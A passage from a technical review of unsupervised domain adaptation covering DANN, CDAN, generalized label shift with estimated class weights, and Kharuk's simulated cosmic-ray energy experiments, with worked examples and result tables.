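The counterexamples prove that bad encoders exist and that the training objective does not exclude them. They do not establish how often a network trained by gradient descent ends up with one, because that depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the path of training, which none of these theorems covers.

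The answer probably depends on the kind of feature. To scramble the digits in MNIST-M, an encoder would have to detect the new background and then rearrange shapes it already separates well, which is more complicated than ignoring the background. A feature like the blood test lacks this protection, because an encoder that uses −u is no more complicated than one that uses u.

*On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) argues that existing theory does not account for all of the improvement from adversarial matching. It proposes judging features both by how well they transfer between domains and by how well they separate the classes. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* proves that if training on unlabelled data has produced accurate enough features, the rate at which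 additional source labels reduce the error depends on a low dimension, not on the much higher dimension of the input.

Checking a particular network is difficult for the same reason that η is unobservable. Wu, Chen and colleagues write in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* that there is currently no practical way to check whether marginal matching has found the right features. When there are several labelled sources, they use features that have the same distribution within each class across all the sources. These features may keep that distribution in the target too, and if they do, they give a lower bound on the target error of any other method, without target labels. With a single source, a developer has to label some target data or rely on experiments with similar problems.

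## Controlled experiments on what alignment does to the features

To find out which kind of encoder DANN produces in practice, researchers train it on problems where they have the target labels but withhold them from the model. The labels let them track target accuracy during training and refit classifiers to the features afterwards.

### Target accuracy during training

Zhao and colleagues used three digit datasets with different class proportions: MNIST, USPS (scanned handwriting) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They converted every image to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels so that one small network with two convolutional layers could process them all. They then trained DANN on four source-target pairs and plotted its accuracy on the target's test images.

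In all four curves, target accuracy rises quickly, peaks in fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly declines, while accuracy on the source training data keeps rising. A straight line fitted to each curve slopes downwards.

This decline fits the lower bound for unequal class proportions, but it could have other causes. A network trained for too long on the source alone can also get worse on the target, and the plots show the unadapted network only as a horizontal line, so they can't rule this out. None of the runs equalised the class proportions, which would have tested whether the imbalance caused the decline.

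A second set of runs comes closer to testing the cause. The team deliberately made the proportions more unequal and used more powerful networks. In one run they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. In another they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. The decline was stronger in both runs, and much larger than the variation between five random starts.

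Under the counting argument, both runs have the same limit. If the original collections had equal numbers of each digit, the thinned-out classes would make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target. With perfectly matched features, source and target error would then add up to at least 0.27, so a perfect source classifier could get at most 73% of the target right. The stronger decline fits this explanation, although the comparison with the first four runs is less controlled because the network also changed.

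Stopping training when target accuracy peaks would avoid most of the decline, but a developer can't locate the peak without target labels, because source accuracy rises both before and after it. Zhao and colleagues also did not fit new classifiers to the features, so the curves can't show whether later training erased information or left it in a form the original classifier couldn't use.

### Removing digits from the target

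Johansson and colleagues did fit new classifiers. Their source was always the complete MNIST collection. In the first version of the experiment, the target was also MNIST, but with more and more digit classes removed. Every kind of image in the target also occurs in the source, so a classifier trained on the source alone should already do well, and any harm must come from the matching. In the second version, the target was MNIST-M, with classes removed in the same way.

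They varied the strength of the matching with a number α between 0 and 0.6, and minimised

2(1 − |α − 0.5|) · ((1 − α) · L_source + α · d),

where d is the adversarial measure of the distance between the two sets of features. At α = 0 only the source loss is left. At α = 0.5 both terms have weight 1, which is standard DANN. At α = 0.6 the source loss has weight 0.72 and the distance 1.08, so matching takes priority.

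For each setting they compared DANN's own classifier with one refitted to the target labels on the same frozen features.

With MNIST as the target, DANN's own classifier got steadily worse as the source and target class proportions diverged. With MNIST-M as the target, matching helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed, DANN did no better than a network trained on the source alone. The refitted classifiers performed similarly to networks trained on target labels from the start, so the adversarial term seemed to have little effect on how well the features could predict the target's labels.

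Matching would misplace target features here because the target lacks some of the source's classes. Suppose the ten digits are equally common in the source and the target has no 0s, 1s or 2s. Those three digits then account for 30% of the source features. If the features match perfectly, 30% of the target features must lie in the same regions, and a perfect source classifier will wrongly label all of them 0, 1 or 2. With k classes removed, the target error is at least k/10, which would explain a steady decline in accuracy.

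The digits that were moved may be no harder to recognise. If the encoder puts the target's sevens where the source's zeros lie, a classifier fitted to target labels can learn to label that region "seven", because the target has no zeros to confuse them with. Information would be erased only if the encoder mixed two of the target's remaining classes in the same region, and the refitted classifiers' results showed little sign of that.

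Features can look less separated in a plot even though a new classifier can still tell the classes apart. When Johansson and colleagues plotted the features for MNIST-M without the digits 0, 1 and 2, the classes looked less clearly separated than they did with equal proportions.

### When the label is a number

The same problem arises when a model estimates a quantity instead of choosing a class. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller et al., 2025) studies this in a setting where scientists train a network on data simulated from known parameters. The network learns to return a probability distribution over the parameters for any new data. The simulations are the source and the real observations are the target. Matching is meant to correct for differences between the simulations and reality.

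The evaluation tested different kinds of mismatch separately. Matching the features reduced the damage from noise and other effects missing from the simulator, but it could fail when the simulated parameters came from the wrong distribution.

A version of the counting argument explains the difference. Suppose a parameter averages 0 in the simulations and 2 in reality. If the features match perfectly, the network's estimates have the same average, m, in both domains. The average error is then m in the simulations and m − 2 in reality, and the sizes of these two errors add up to at least 2. A network that is right on average in the simulations will therefore underestimate the real values by 2 on average. Extra noise doesn't create this conflict, because it doesn't change the parameter's distribution.

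In the simplest case, alignment again misplaces the information. An encoder could match the domains by subtracting 2 from every real observation, and anyone who knew this could add the 2 back. But we cannot tell from the unlabelled data whether the shift came from the instrument, in which case subtracting it is right, or from the parameter itself.

### Measuring how well the classes separate

Two studies of photographs were less reassuring than the digit experiment. The first, *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), compared features from DANN with features from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DANN started from the same pretrained network. The test images came from Office-31, which has 31 categories of object in three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam images and DSLR photographs.

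One of the two measures of separability was the error rate of a new classifier, a small neural network trained on the features. This error rate was higher for DANN in both the source and target domains.

The other measure comes from linear discriminant analysis. For a direction w in feature space, it is

J(w) = (variance between the class averages along w) / (variance within the classes along w),

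and the analysis looks for the directions that make this ratio as large as possible. Chen and colleagues found lower values for DANN. *Dynamic Weighted Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* plots the same kind of ratio beside the maximum mean discrepancy for DANN, and treats the problem as one of balance, since a method can put too much weight on either matching or separation.

J can fall sharply with little loss of accuracy. If two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages at −5 and +5, J is 25 and a threshold at 0 makes almost no errors. If the encoder moves the averages to −2.5 and +2.5, J falls by three quarters to 6.25, but the threshold still classifies 99.4% of cases correctly. J can also fail to reflect differences between classes that have the same average. If one class lies at 0 and the other is split evenly between −5 and +5, both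 averages are 0 and so is J, yet a classifier that uses the distance from 0 separates the classes. An encoder could lower J in this way, without erasing any information, by placing source and target examples of a class in different spots.

The error rate of the new classifier is therefore the more direct evidence of the two.

### Which directions survive

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause with a singular value decomposition. They arranged the features of a batch of images as a table with one row per image, then broke it down into directions ordered by singular value, which measures how strongly each direction is present in the batch. They did this separately for source and target, and compared the strongest direction in one domain with the strongest in the other, the second with the second, and so on. A small angle between two directions means that they represent similar features.

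They concluded that only the directions with the largest singular values tend to carry over between domains. Adversarial training favours these and suppresses the weaker ones, which contain much of the structure that separates the classes. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that the weaker directions may reflect differences between the domains, so the adversarial term penalises them, but they may also carry information about the label. The blood test in the two-hospital example has both properties.

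To test the idea, the team added a penalty to the training loss,

L_BSP = Σ (σ²_S,i + σ²_T,i), summed over i = 1 to k,

where σ_S,i and σ_T,i are the i-th largest singular values in the source and target batches. The penalty shrinks the k strongest directions, so the weaker ones count for relatively more. DANN's average accuracy over the six pairs of domains in Office-31 rose from 82.2% to 87.7%. From webcam images to Amazon pictures it rose from 67.4% to 73.0%.

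This is good evidence that the weaker directions matter for the target, but weaker evidence that DANN had erased them. A small singular value means that the features vary little along that direction, and a classifier can compensate with a larger weight. If an encoder divides one feature by 10 and changes nothing else, no information is lost and J for the best single direction stays the same. But a classifier trained for a limited time may hardly learn to use that feature. The penalty may have helped by keeping information in the features, or by making information that was already there easier to learn from.

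### Measuring the ideal joint error

The second study, *Transferable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019), measured J_Z, the third term of the bound, which it calls the ideal joint error. The researchers trained a new classifier on labelled features from both domains and added its error rates on the two domains. The task was VisDA-2017, where the source images are renderings of 3D models and the target images are photographs.

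The joint error was substantially higher on DANN's features than on the pretrained ResNet-50's. It was also higher for maximum classifier discrepancy, which adapts the features using two classifiers that disagree on target examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the differences between the domains breaks up the structure that separates the classes. As further evidence, they computed the singular values of the network's weight matrices, whereas Chen and colleagues had used those of the features. DANN's singular values were more spread out, with a heavier tail, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a sign of distorted features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a similar result, a much higher joint error for DANN than for the pretrained ResNet-50, and infers that invariant features are not enough for a tight bound on target error.

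Yet DANN was far more accurate on the photographs than the unadapted network, at 63.7% compared with 40.2%. This is compatible with a higher joint error, which can reduce the best achievable accuracy while the model still gets closer to it. The 23.5-point gain is the net effect of DANN on the losses from erasure and misplacement. If DANN had lost 5 points by erasing information, for example, it must have gained 28.5 by reducing misplacement.

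Liu and colleagues' own method doesn't change the ceiling, because it freezes the encoder and trains only a two-layer classifier. In up to 10 small steps, it changes an example's features to make the discriminator less able to identify the domain and, for source examples, to make the classifier less accurate as well. A penalty keeps the changed features close to the original ones. The classifier then learns to label the changed source examples correctly and to make the same prediction for a target example before and after the change.

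This method reached 71.9% on VisDA-2017 without any target labels, and 88.4% on Office-31, where DANN reached 82.7%. The pretrained features must therefore have contained enough information for at least 71.9% accuracy on the photographs. On Office-31, removing the part that uses the discriminator lowered the average only to 86.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on aligning the domains.

### Why the results differ

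Part of the disagreement arises because Johansson and colleagues fitted the new classifier to the target alone, while Liu and colleagues required one classifier to work in both domains. A joint classifier can make errors even when the features keep the target's information, if they put it in the wrong place. If the target's sevens lie where the source's zeros lie, a classifier for the target can label them all correctly, but a joint classifier must misclassify either the target's sevens or the source's zeros. With ten equally common digits in the source, this conflict alone adds 0.10 to the joint error.

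The gap is even larger for the two-hospital encoder that reverses the blood test, where the joint error is 0.85 but a classifier fitted to the target is 95% accurate. A rise in joint error therefore shows a problem with the features, but not that information is missing from them. The target error within the joint measurement doesn't show that either, because the joint classifier may make more errors on the target in exchange for fewer on the source.

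The baselines also differ. In the digit experiment, the run with α = 0 used the same network and source data without the adversarial term, so any difference can be attributed to the matching. The photograph studies compared DANN with a pretrained network. If that network was not trained further on the source, the comparison mixes two changes, because DANN's encoder learned from both the source labels and the discriminator. Training on renderings could by itself overwrite details that the network had learned from real photographs. A fair control would be the same pretrained network, trained on the source for equally long with λ set to zero.

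The kind of information at risk is probably different too. The source loss preserves the shape of a digit, but a pretrained network also contains many features that the source labels don't need, such as the texture of real materials, which may be missing from the renderings. If these features also identify the domain, the adversarial term can remove them, because the source loss doesn't preserve them, as with the blood test. Erasure is plausibly rare with digits and more common with pretrained networks, but neither photograph study tests this directly.

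Unequal class proportions are an unlikely explanation for the results on photographs, because the features there were far from matched. Liu and colleagues report the A-distance, which is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a new classifier trained to identify the domain from the features. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. From webcam images to Amazon pictures, the A-distance was 1.86 for ResNet-50 and 1.44 for DANN, so a new classifier could still identify the domain of DANN's features 86% of the time. From DSLR to webcam images, DANN hardly changed the A-distance (1.27 to 1.23) or the accuracy (96.7% to 96.9%).

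For the counting argument to limit accuracy with features this different, the class proportions would have to differ by more than 0.72 in total variation. Whatever happened to the features on these tasks, it happened well before they were invariant. (The A-distance of Liu and colleagues' own method, 1.04 on the harder pair, is not comparable, because they computed it on the changed examples and not on the original features.)

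### What a refitted classifier can show

A refitted classifier's accuracy on fresh target examples is a lower bound, up to sampling error, on what the best classifier could achieve. A high score does not mean that a developer could have avoided the loss, because the refitted classifier was trained on target labels, which are not available in unsupervised adaptation.

A good result also does not show that the encoder did anything useful. An encoder with enough features can pass most of the image through unchanged, leaving a flexible classifier to do the recognition. Comparing several encoders with the same type of classifier and the same number of labels reduces this problem.

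A poor result is harder to interpret, especially when labels are few. Office-31 has 4,652 images in 31 categories, an average of about 50 per category in each domain, which is not much for training a classifier on 2,048 features. A researcher can repeat the test with more labels and more flexible classifiers. If the gap between two encoders closes, both had kept the information. Erasure becomes more likely if the gap remains, but it is still unproven because an untried classifier might recover the information.

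The loss of a single feature can also be easy to miss in overall accuracy. If a feature determines the answer for only 2% of target examples, erasing it lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. A more sensitive test is to predict the feature itself from Z. At the target hospital, a researcher would try to predict the blood test result instead of the diagnosis.

The baseline for that test should be the accuracy a classifier can reach from the checklist alone. The checklist and the blood test are both related to the disease and agree for 77% of patients, so a classifier can predict the blood test with 77% accuracy even if the encoder has kept only the checklist. Only a higher score shows that Z contains anything more about the blood test.

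## Matching class by class, with corrected class proportions

Matching the overall feature distributions can align the target's sevens with the source's zeros. Matching each class separately would prevent this, but it requires target labels, which aren't available. In place of those labels, researchers have mainly used the model's own predictions on target examples and an estimate of how common each class is in the target.

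### Showing the discriminator the predicted class

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which changes the input of DANN's discriminator to the outer product of the features and the predicted class probabilities, or every feature multiplied by every probability. Suppose an image has the features (2, −1) and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The product has a cat row, (1.8, −0.9), and a dog row, (0.2, −0.1). If the classifier is certain, one row contains the features and the others contain zeros. The discriminator can then compare source cats with the target examples that the classifier calls cats.

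Appending the probabilities to the features would supply the same numbers in a less useful form. Averaged over many images, the appended list gives the mean features and the mean probabilities separately, whereas the product gives each class's mean features multiplied by that class's share of the images. Appending did not work well in the team's tests.

The rest of the training follows DANN, except that the reversed gradient reaches the class predictions as well as the encoder. The product can be very large, with 63,488 entries for 2,048 features and 31 classes. When it had more than 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues multiplied the features and the probabilities each by its own fixed random matrix, which brought them to the same length, and then multiplied the results element by element. On Office-31, this lowered average accuracy from 87.7% with the full product to 87.0% or 86.4%, depending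 on the type of random matrix.

Uncertain predictions can harm the matching, so a variant weights each example in the discriminator's loss by

1 + exp(−H),

where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. A certain prediction has H = 0 and a weight of 2. A prediction spread evenly over 31 classes has a weight of 1.03. An example the classifier knows nothing about therefore still counts half as much as a certain one, and a confidently wrong prediction counts in full.

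With ResNet-50, average accuracy on Office-31 rose from 82.2% with DANN to 86.6% with CDAN, and to 87.7% with CDAN and the entropy weights. On Office-Home, which has 65 categories in four styles of image, it rose from 57.6% to 63.8%, and to 65.8% with the entropy weights. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies CDAN to sound recordings from different devices.

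### Why wrong predictions go unnoticed

*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN's objective equals DANN's if the discriminators can compute any function and both domains share one classifier. Both discriminators then have the same information. DANN's discriminator receives Z and can compute the product of Z and the prediction, because the prediction is a function of Z. CDAN's discriminator receives that product and can recover Z by adding up its rows, because the class probabilities sum to 1.

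In the two-hospital example, the worst encoder outputs the checklist result s in the source and the reversed blood test, −u, in the target. A classifier trained on the source predicts disease whenever Z is +1, so it misclassifies 95% of target patients. But the product of features and predictions has the same distribution at both hospitals, so CDAN's objective is as low as it would be for an encoder that used the blood test correctly.

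CDAN's gains must therefore come from how training proceeds. A real discriminator is small and trains for a limited time, and the product gives it comparisons by class that it would otherwise have to learn. Long and colleagues found that a new classifier was less accurate at identifying the domain from CDAN's features than from DANN's, so CDAN also matched the overall distributions better. CDAN probably helps when most target predictions are right from the start, because the matching then pulls examples towards their own class. When predictions are wrong, it pulls examples towards the wrong class and strengthens the error.

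Unequal class proportions are also a problem for CDAN. Even with perfect predictions, if a class is more common in the target than in the source, its row of the product is nonzero more often in the target, and the discriminator can detect the difference. The encoder can remove this difference only by causing some wrong predictions.

### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues to CDAN and to any number of classes, and then proposed a different goal. A representation satisfies generalized label shift if

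p_S(Z | Y = y) = p_T(Z | Y = y) for every class y.

This is conditional invariance, with class proportions allowed to differ between domains. The encoder must give each class the same distribution of features in both domains, but the inputs themselves may look entirely different. Ordinary label shift assumes that each class has the same distribution of raw inputs in both domains, which is false for a task like moving from renderings to photographs.

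Their main guarantee is that, under this condition, every classifier on Z satisfies

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2B,

where B is the classifier's highest error rate on any single class in the source. The proof is short. If the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier has the same error rate on that class in both. Each domain's total error is an average of these rates, so neither total can exceed B. If the worst class has an error rate of 6%, the two errors add up to at most 12%, whatever the target's class proportions are.

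A second theorem covers features that match only approximately. With k classes,

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ B · Σ |p_S(Y = y) − p_T(Y = y)| + 2(k − 1)Δ,

where Δ is the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. For the 65 classes of Office-Home, the factor in front of Δ is 128, so a difference of one percentage point already makes the bound exceed 1.

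Without target labels, training cannot enforce the condition directly. It can enforce a consequence of it. Let w_y be the share of class y in the target divided by its share in the source. If generalized label shift holds, then

p_T(Z) = Σ w_y · p_S(Z, Y = y).

In words, the target's features have the same distribution as the source's once each source example counts according to the weight of its class.

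The reverse implication also requires the feature space to divide into regions, one per class, with every example in its class's region in both domains. This assumes that the error class-wise matching should prevent does not occur. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, both classes are equally common in both domains, so all the weights are 1 and the weighted distributions match perfectly, yet every target prediction is wrong.

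### Estimating the class weights

The weights w depend on the target's class proportions, which a developer can estimate from the classifier's errors on the source and its predictions on the target. Let C be the source confusion matrix, whose entries are the shares of source examples with each combination of predicted and true class. Let μ be the vector whose entries are the shares of target examples predicted to be in each class. Under generalized label shift, μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ if C is invertible.

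For example, suppose half of the source examples are positive, and the classifier is right on 90% of the positives and 80% of the negatives.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted negative | 0.05 | 0.40 |

On the target, the classifier calls 83% of the examples positive. The weights then satisfy

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₀ = 0.83
0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₀ = 0.17,

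which gives w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. Multiplying by the source shares of 50% gives a target with 90% positives. Simply counting the predictions would have given 83%.

The calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same errors within each class in both domains. If it recognised only 70% of the target's positives, it would label 65% of the target positive, and the same equations would give a positive share of 64% instead of the true 90%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues saw errors of this size. They trained a network on USPS digits with some classes thinned out and applied it to MNIST without adaptation. The estimated weight for the digit 4 was 4.21, but the true weight was 2.16. The network had misclassified 38% of the nines and 24% of the sixes as fours.

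Estimating the weights from an adapted network creates a different problem. Suppose DANN has matched the features perfectly in the two-class example and makes no source errors. The classifier then predicts "positive" for half of the target, C has 0.5 in both diagonal entries, and the estimated weights are 1 and 1. The team proved that, in general, once the source error is zero and the weighted features match, the estimate returns whatever weights the matching used, right or wrong. The weights therefore have to improve before the match is complete. The team also proved that an estimate gets no worse if the predicted share of a class lies between its true target share and the share required by the current matching. In their experiments, this condition held for most classes, but not for all of them early in training.

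Small sampling errors can greatly change the result of inverting C, so in practice they instead looked for the nonnegative weights that best fit μ = Cw and imply class shares that sum to 1. After each pass through the data, they set the weights to the average of the old values and the new estimate.

### Weighting the adversarial loss

The weights enter the discriminator's loss on the source side only:

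L_disc = average over source of w_y · log(1/r) + average over target of log(1/r),

where r is again the probability that the discriminator gave to the correct domain. In the two-class example, each positive source example counts 1.8 times and each negative one 0.2 times. The discriminator then compares two collections that are both 90% positive, and the encoder no longer has to change the proportion of positive predictions to fool it. The source classification loss uses different weights, which make every class count equally, because the guarantee depends on the worst class.

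The 2020 tests used the standard image datasets, along with versions whose source data kept only 30% of the examples in the first half of the classes. The results below, in percent, are for these reduced versions.

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights | CDAN | CDAN, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 93.2 |
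| VisDA-2017 | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Office-31 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Office-Home | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 61.2 |

With unequal class proportions, plain DANN was hardly better than no adaptation on the two Office collections. On the original collections, whose classes are more balanced, the weights added only 1.2 to 2.7 points to DANN and 0.1 to 1.1 points to CDAN. All these results use the highest test accuracy reached during training, which a developer could not have identified without target labels. Reporting the highest accuracy favours plain DANN, because its accuracy fell after a few passes over the training data.

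The weighted versions did not decline in this way, which suggests that unequal proportions also contributed to the decline in Zhao and colleagues' training curves. In a more direct test, the team added the true weights only to the discriminator's loss, and accuracy on the thinned-out digits rose from 83.2% to 94.4%. Reweighting only the classification loss gave 84.5%. So most of the lost accuracy came from matching the domains despite their unequal class proportions.

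The errors on individual digits fit the same explanation. When the source was USPS with some of its 0s to 4s removed, those digits were relatively more common in the target, and DANN had to align some of them with digits 5 to 9. It misclassified 26% of the target's 3s as 5s, 18% of the 4s as 9s and 16% of the 1s as 8s. With estimated weights, these errors fell to 9%, 2% and 0.3%. After weighting, accuracy was lowest for 7s, at 82%, and their estimated weight was too low, at 0.55 compared with a true 0.70.

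### When the label is an energy

A confusion matrix needs a limited number of classes, but many scientific labels are continuous. Kharuk studied such a case with simulated air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. Physicists train a network on simulated showers and apply it to observed ones to recover the energy spectrum. This spectrum is the distribution of the label, so a method that makes the simulated and observed label distributions agree would spoil the measurement.

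The simulated detector has nine stations in a square grid, 1,500 metres apart. Each station records a pulse as 64 samples. The label E is the base-10 logarithm of the energy in units of 10¹⁸ electronvolts, and it lies between 0 and 1. At distance r from the shower's axis, the total signal is

S = 100 · 10^E · (r / 800 m)^(−β),

with β = 3 in the source. A small transformer network combines the nine stations and estimates E.

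Training uses three sets of events. The network learns to estimate energy from 40,000 labelled simulations spread evenly over all energies. The target has 30,000 unlabelled events with a mean E of 0.286. The discriminator compares these with a separate set of 30,000 simulated events, whose energies follow the physicist's guess at the target spectrum. If the guess is wrong, the discriminator can detect the difference in energies.

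Kharuk first introduced three differences separately:

- **Pulse shape.** Target pulses have a sharper peak but the same total signal, so the shape is irrelevant to the energy.
- **Slope.** In the target, β = 3 + 0.5E. At 1,600 metres, a shower with E = 1 leaves 29% less signal than the simulation predicts, so that station alone would suggest an E that is 0.15 too low.
- **Spectrum.** The physics is identical, but the guessed spectrum has a mean of 0.4.

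The main measure of error is the Wasserstein distance between the recovered and the true target spectrum. It is 0.003 when the simulation is perfect.

| Difference | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Slope | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Spectrum | 0.003 | 0.009 |

DANN corrected the two conditional shifts, but it made the results worse when only the spectrum differed. It moved the recovered energies towards the guess, and training collapsed when λ was 0.15 or more. When the pulse shape and slope were both wrong but the guess was correct, DANN reduced the average error per event from 0.15 to 0.065 and reached a spectrum error of 0.009.

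Combining a wrong slope with a wrong spectrum was much more harmful. Without adaptation the spectrum error was 0.143, and DANN reached 0.14 at best. The unadapted network had compressed the range of energies, and DANN stretched it too far. When only the spectrum differs, target events look like training events, so the network cannot shift its estimates for one group without shifting those for the other, and the labelled events limit the damage. When the slope differs too, the encoder can treat target events separately and shift their energies towards the guess without raising the source loss.

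### Reweighting by predicted energy

Kharuk's remedy, adaptive domain adaptation, applies the idea of class weights to a continuous label. After each pass through the data, it sorts the predicted energies into ten bins and gives each simulated event in bin b the weight

w_b = (share of target events in b) / (share of simulated comparison events in b).

The weights stay between 0.01 and 30, and a moving average smooths them. They apply only to the adversarial loss. With these weights, the distribution of predicted energies is the same in both sets, so the discriminator has to rely on other differences, such as the slope.

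This method uses the predictions without correcting them, whereas the confusion matrix corrects for known errors. If the network overestimates the target's energies, the high-energy bins receive too much weight, and the discriminator then does not penalize the overestimate. With β = 3 − 0.2E, the network does overestimate, and the error grew from 0.05 to 0.09 as the guess moved away from the truth. With β = 3 + 0.5E, the network underestimates, so a guess that was too high partly cancelled the bias, and the error fell from 0.078 to 0.046.

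Kharuk repeated the comparison for guesses whose mean differed from the true mean by up to about 0.3.

| Differences | No adaptation | DANN | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope and spectrum, correct guess | 0.143 for the steepest slope | 0.008–0.030 | about 0.05 |
| Slope and spectrum, guess off by 0.3 | 0.143 for the steepest slope | 0.09–0.29 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Pulse shape and spectrum | 0.057 | good only near a correct guess | about 0.01 near a correct guess, 0.10–0.23 when off by 0.3 |
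| All three | 0.07–0.08 | up to several times the unadapted error | up to about 0.12 |

The adaptive method is safer than DANN when the guess is poor, but it is not always better than not adapting the network at all. In the hardest case with all three differences, its error is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for the unadapted network.

The iterated version can reduce this error. It uses the recovered spectrum as the next guess, simulates new comparison events from it and trains again. With all three differences and a very poor initial guess, a few rounds lowered the error from 0.113 to 0.045, but in a milder case iteration raised it from 0.055 to 0.062. Kharuk suggests stopping when the recovered spectrum barely changes between rounds. A stable spectrum can still be wrong, because a biased network can reproduce its own bias.

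For pulse shape and spectrum together, the best method first trained the pulse-processing part of the network without energy labels, then froze it. That part never learned the guessed energies from labels, but a wrong guess still biased its matching. One or two iterations reduced the error to about 0.01 for guesses that were off by 0.11 to 0.31. Attaching the adaptive method's discriminator to individual stations gave an error of about 0.035 for every guess, without iteration.

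The same station-level discriminator did not help when the slope was wrong. It receives a pulse but not the station's distance from the axis, and with a different slope the same pulse corresponds to different energies at different distances. Making each station's features invariant then removes a difference that the network needs. A discriminator that receives the whole event allows a better solution, because nine signals at nine distances reveal both the slope and the energy.

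Kharuk also tried a direct equivalent of class-wise matching, minimising the maximum mean discrepancy within each bin of predicted energy. This failed because a biased network sorts target events into the wrong bins, and the matching then aligns them with simulated events of a different energy. CDAN can fail for the same reason.

### Choosing the strength of matching without target labels

The result depends on λ, and the discriminator's loss doesn't help in choosing it. In Kharuk's slope experiment, the loss settled at the value for random guessing whether or not the adaptation had worked. A new classifier could still identify the domain from the frozen features, and its accuracy rose from 83% before adaptation to 94% after the most successful adaptation. The network needed the slope to estimate the energy, and the slope also reveals the domain. Here the adversarial term changed how the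 network used domain-specific information without removing it.

Kharuk proposes a selection procedure in three steps.

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on source events only. If it reconstructs target events equally well, do not adapt. The ratio of target error to source error was 1.0 when only the spectrum differed and about 20 for the pulse shape or the slope.
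2. Discard any setting for which more than 30% of the runs have a source error over three times that of the unadapted network.
3. Train several networks from different random starts for each remaining λ, and measure how far apart their recovered spectra are. This spread is near zero for very small λ, rises to a peak, falls to a minimum and rises again. Choose the minimum beyond the peak.

Restricting the choice to values beyond the peak matters because unadapted networks also produce similar spectra, but those spectra are wrong. In every case Kharuk studied, the procedure yielded a setting whose spectrum error was within 25% of the best available.

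Kharuk compared this spread with three alternatives in the case with the wrong pulse shape and slope. A rank correlation of +1 means a signal ranks the settings in the same order as the true error.

| Signal | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| How easily a new classifier identifies the domain | +0.3 |
| Difference between features within bins of predicted energy | +0.77 |
| Stability of one network's predictions under small changes to the input | −0.4 to −0.7 |
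| Agreement between networks from different random starts | +1.00 |

Stability within one network was misleading because a network can be consistently wrong. Agreement between networks is better evidence, but they could all still share a bias from the same guess.

The autoencoder test can also miss a detector fault. Suppose the real detector recorded every signal 26% too strongly. Each event would look exactly like an ordinary shower with E higher by 0.1, so the autoencoder would reconstruct it well and the test result would count against adapting. No analysis of the unlabelled events could distinguish this fault from a true difference in the spectrum.

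### Learning the invariant features from several sources

With more than one labelled source, a developer can match classes using true labels. Wu and colleagues build on conditionally invariant components, which are features that help predict the label and have the same distribution within each class in every source and in the target. The basic method minimises the average source error plus a penalty on differences between sources within each class. It uses no target predictions, so it avoids the self-confirming loops of the previous methods.

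To handle different class proportions, Wu and colleagues train this classifier, estimate the class weights from its confusion matrix, and train again with weighted source examples. For a classifier h on these features, they prove

target error ≤ weighted source error + error in the weights + Ψ,

where the error in the weights is the largest error for any class, averaged over the sources, and Ψ is the largest remaining difference between a source and the target within any class. The first term is measurable. Ψ is not, because it involves target labels, but agreement across several varied sources makes a small Ψ more plausible. Wu and colleagues doubt that repeating the procedure would improve it without target labels, whereas Kharuk's repetitions helped in some simulated cases and slightly hurt in another.

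The penalty does not constrain the encoder on inputs that no source contains. If none of the source hospitals runs the blood test, their records do not determine what the encoder does when u is not 0. JointDIP, another of Wu and colleagues' methods, adds unlabelled target data and matches the joint distribution of the invariant components and the new features between source and target. If the checklist is the invariant component, an encoder that outputs s in the source and −u in the target no longer passes, because its output always agrees with the checklist in the source but agrees in only 23% of target patients. This rules out the reversed test, but also the correct use of the test, where agreement in the target is 77%.

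### What class-wise matching still removes

The last example shows the same limit that kept the two-hospital encoders from exceeding 80% accuracy. When the class proportions are equal, exact conditional invariance keeps target accuracy at or below the best accuracy possible on the source inputs, no matter how informative the target inputs are.

The loss does not require a feature to be completely absent from the source. Suppose the source hospital runs the blood test on 5% of the patients in each class, chosen at random, and the target hospital tests everyone. The best accuracy possible in the source is

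0.95 · 0.80 + 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.8075,

so with class-wise matching the target accuracy is at most about 81%. Yet an ordinary classifier, trained on enough source patients and without any matching, would learn from the tested 5% what the result means, and would be right for 95% of target patients.

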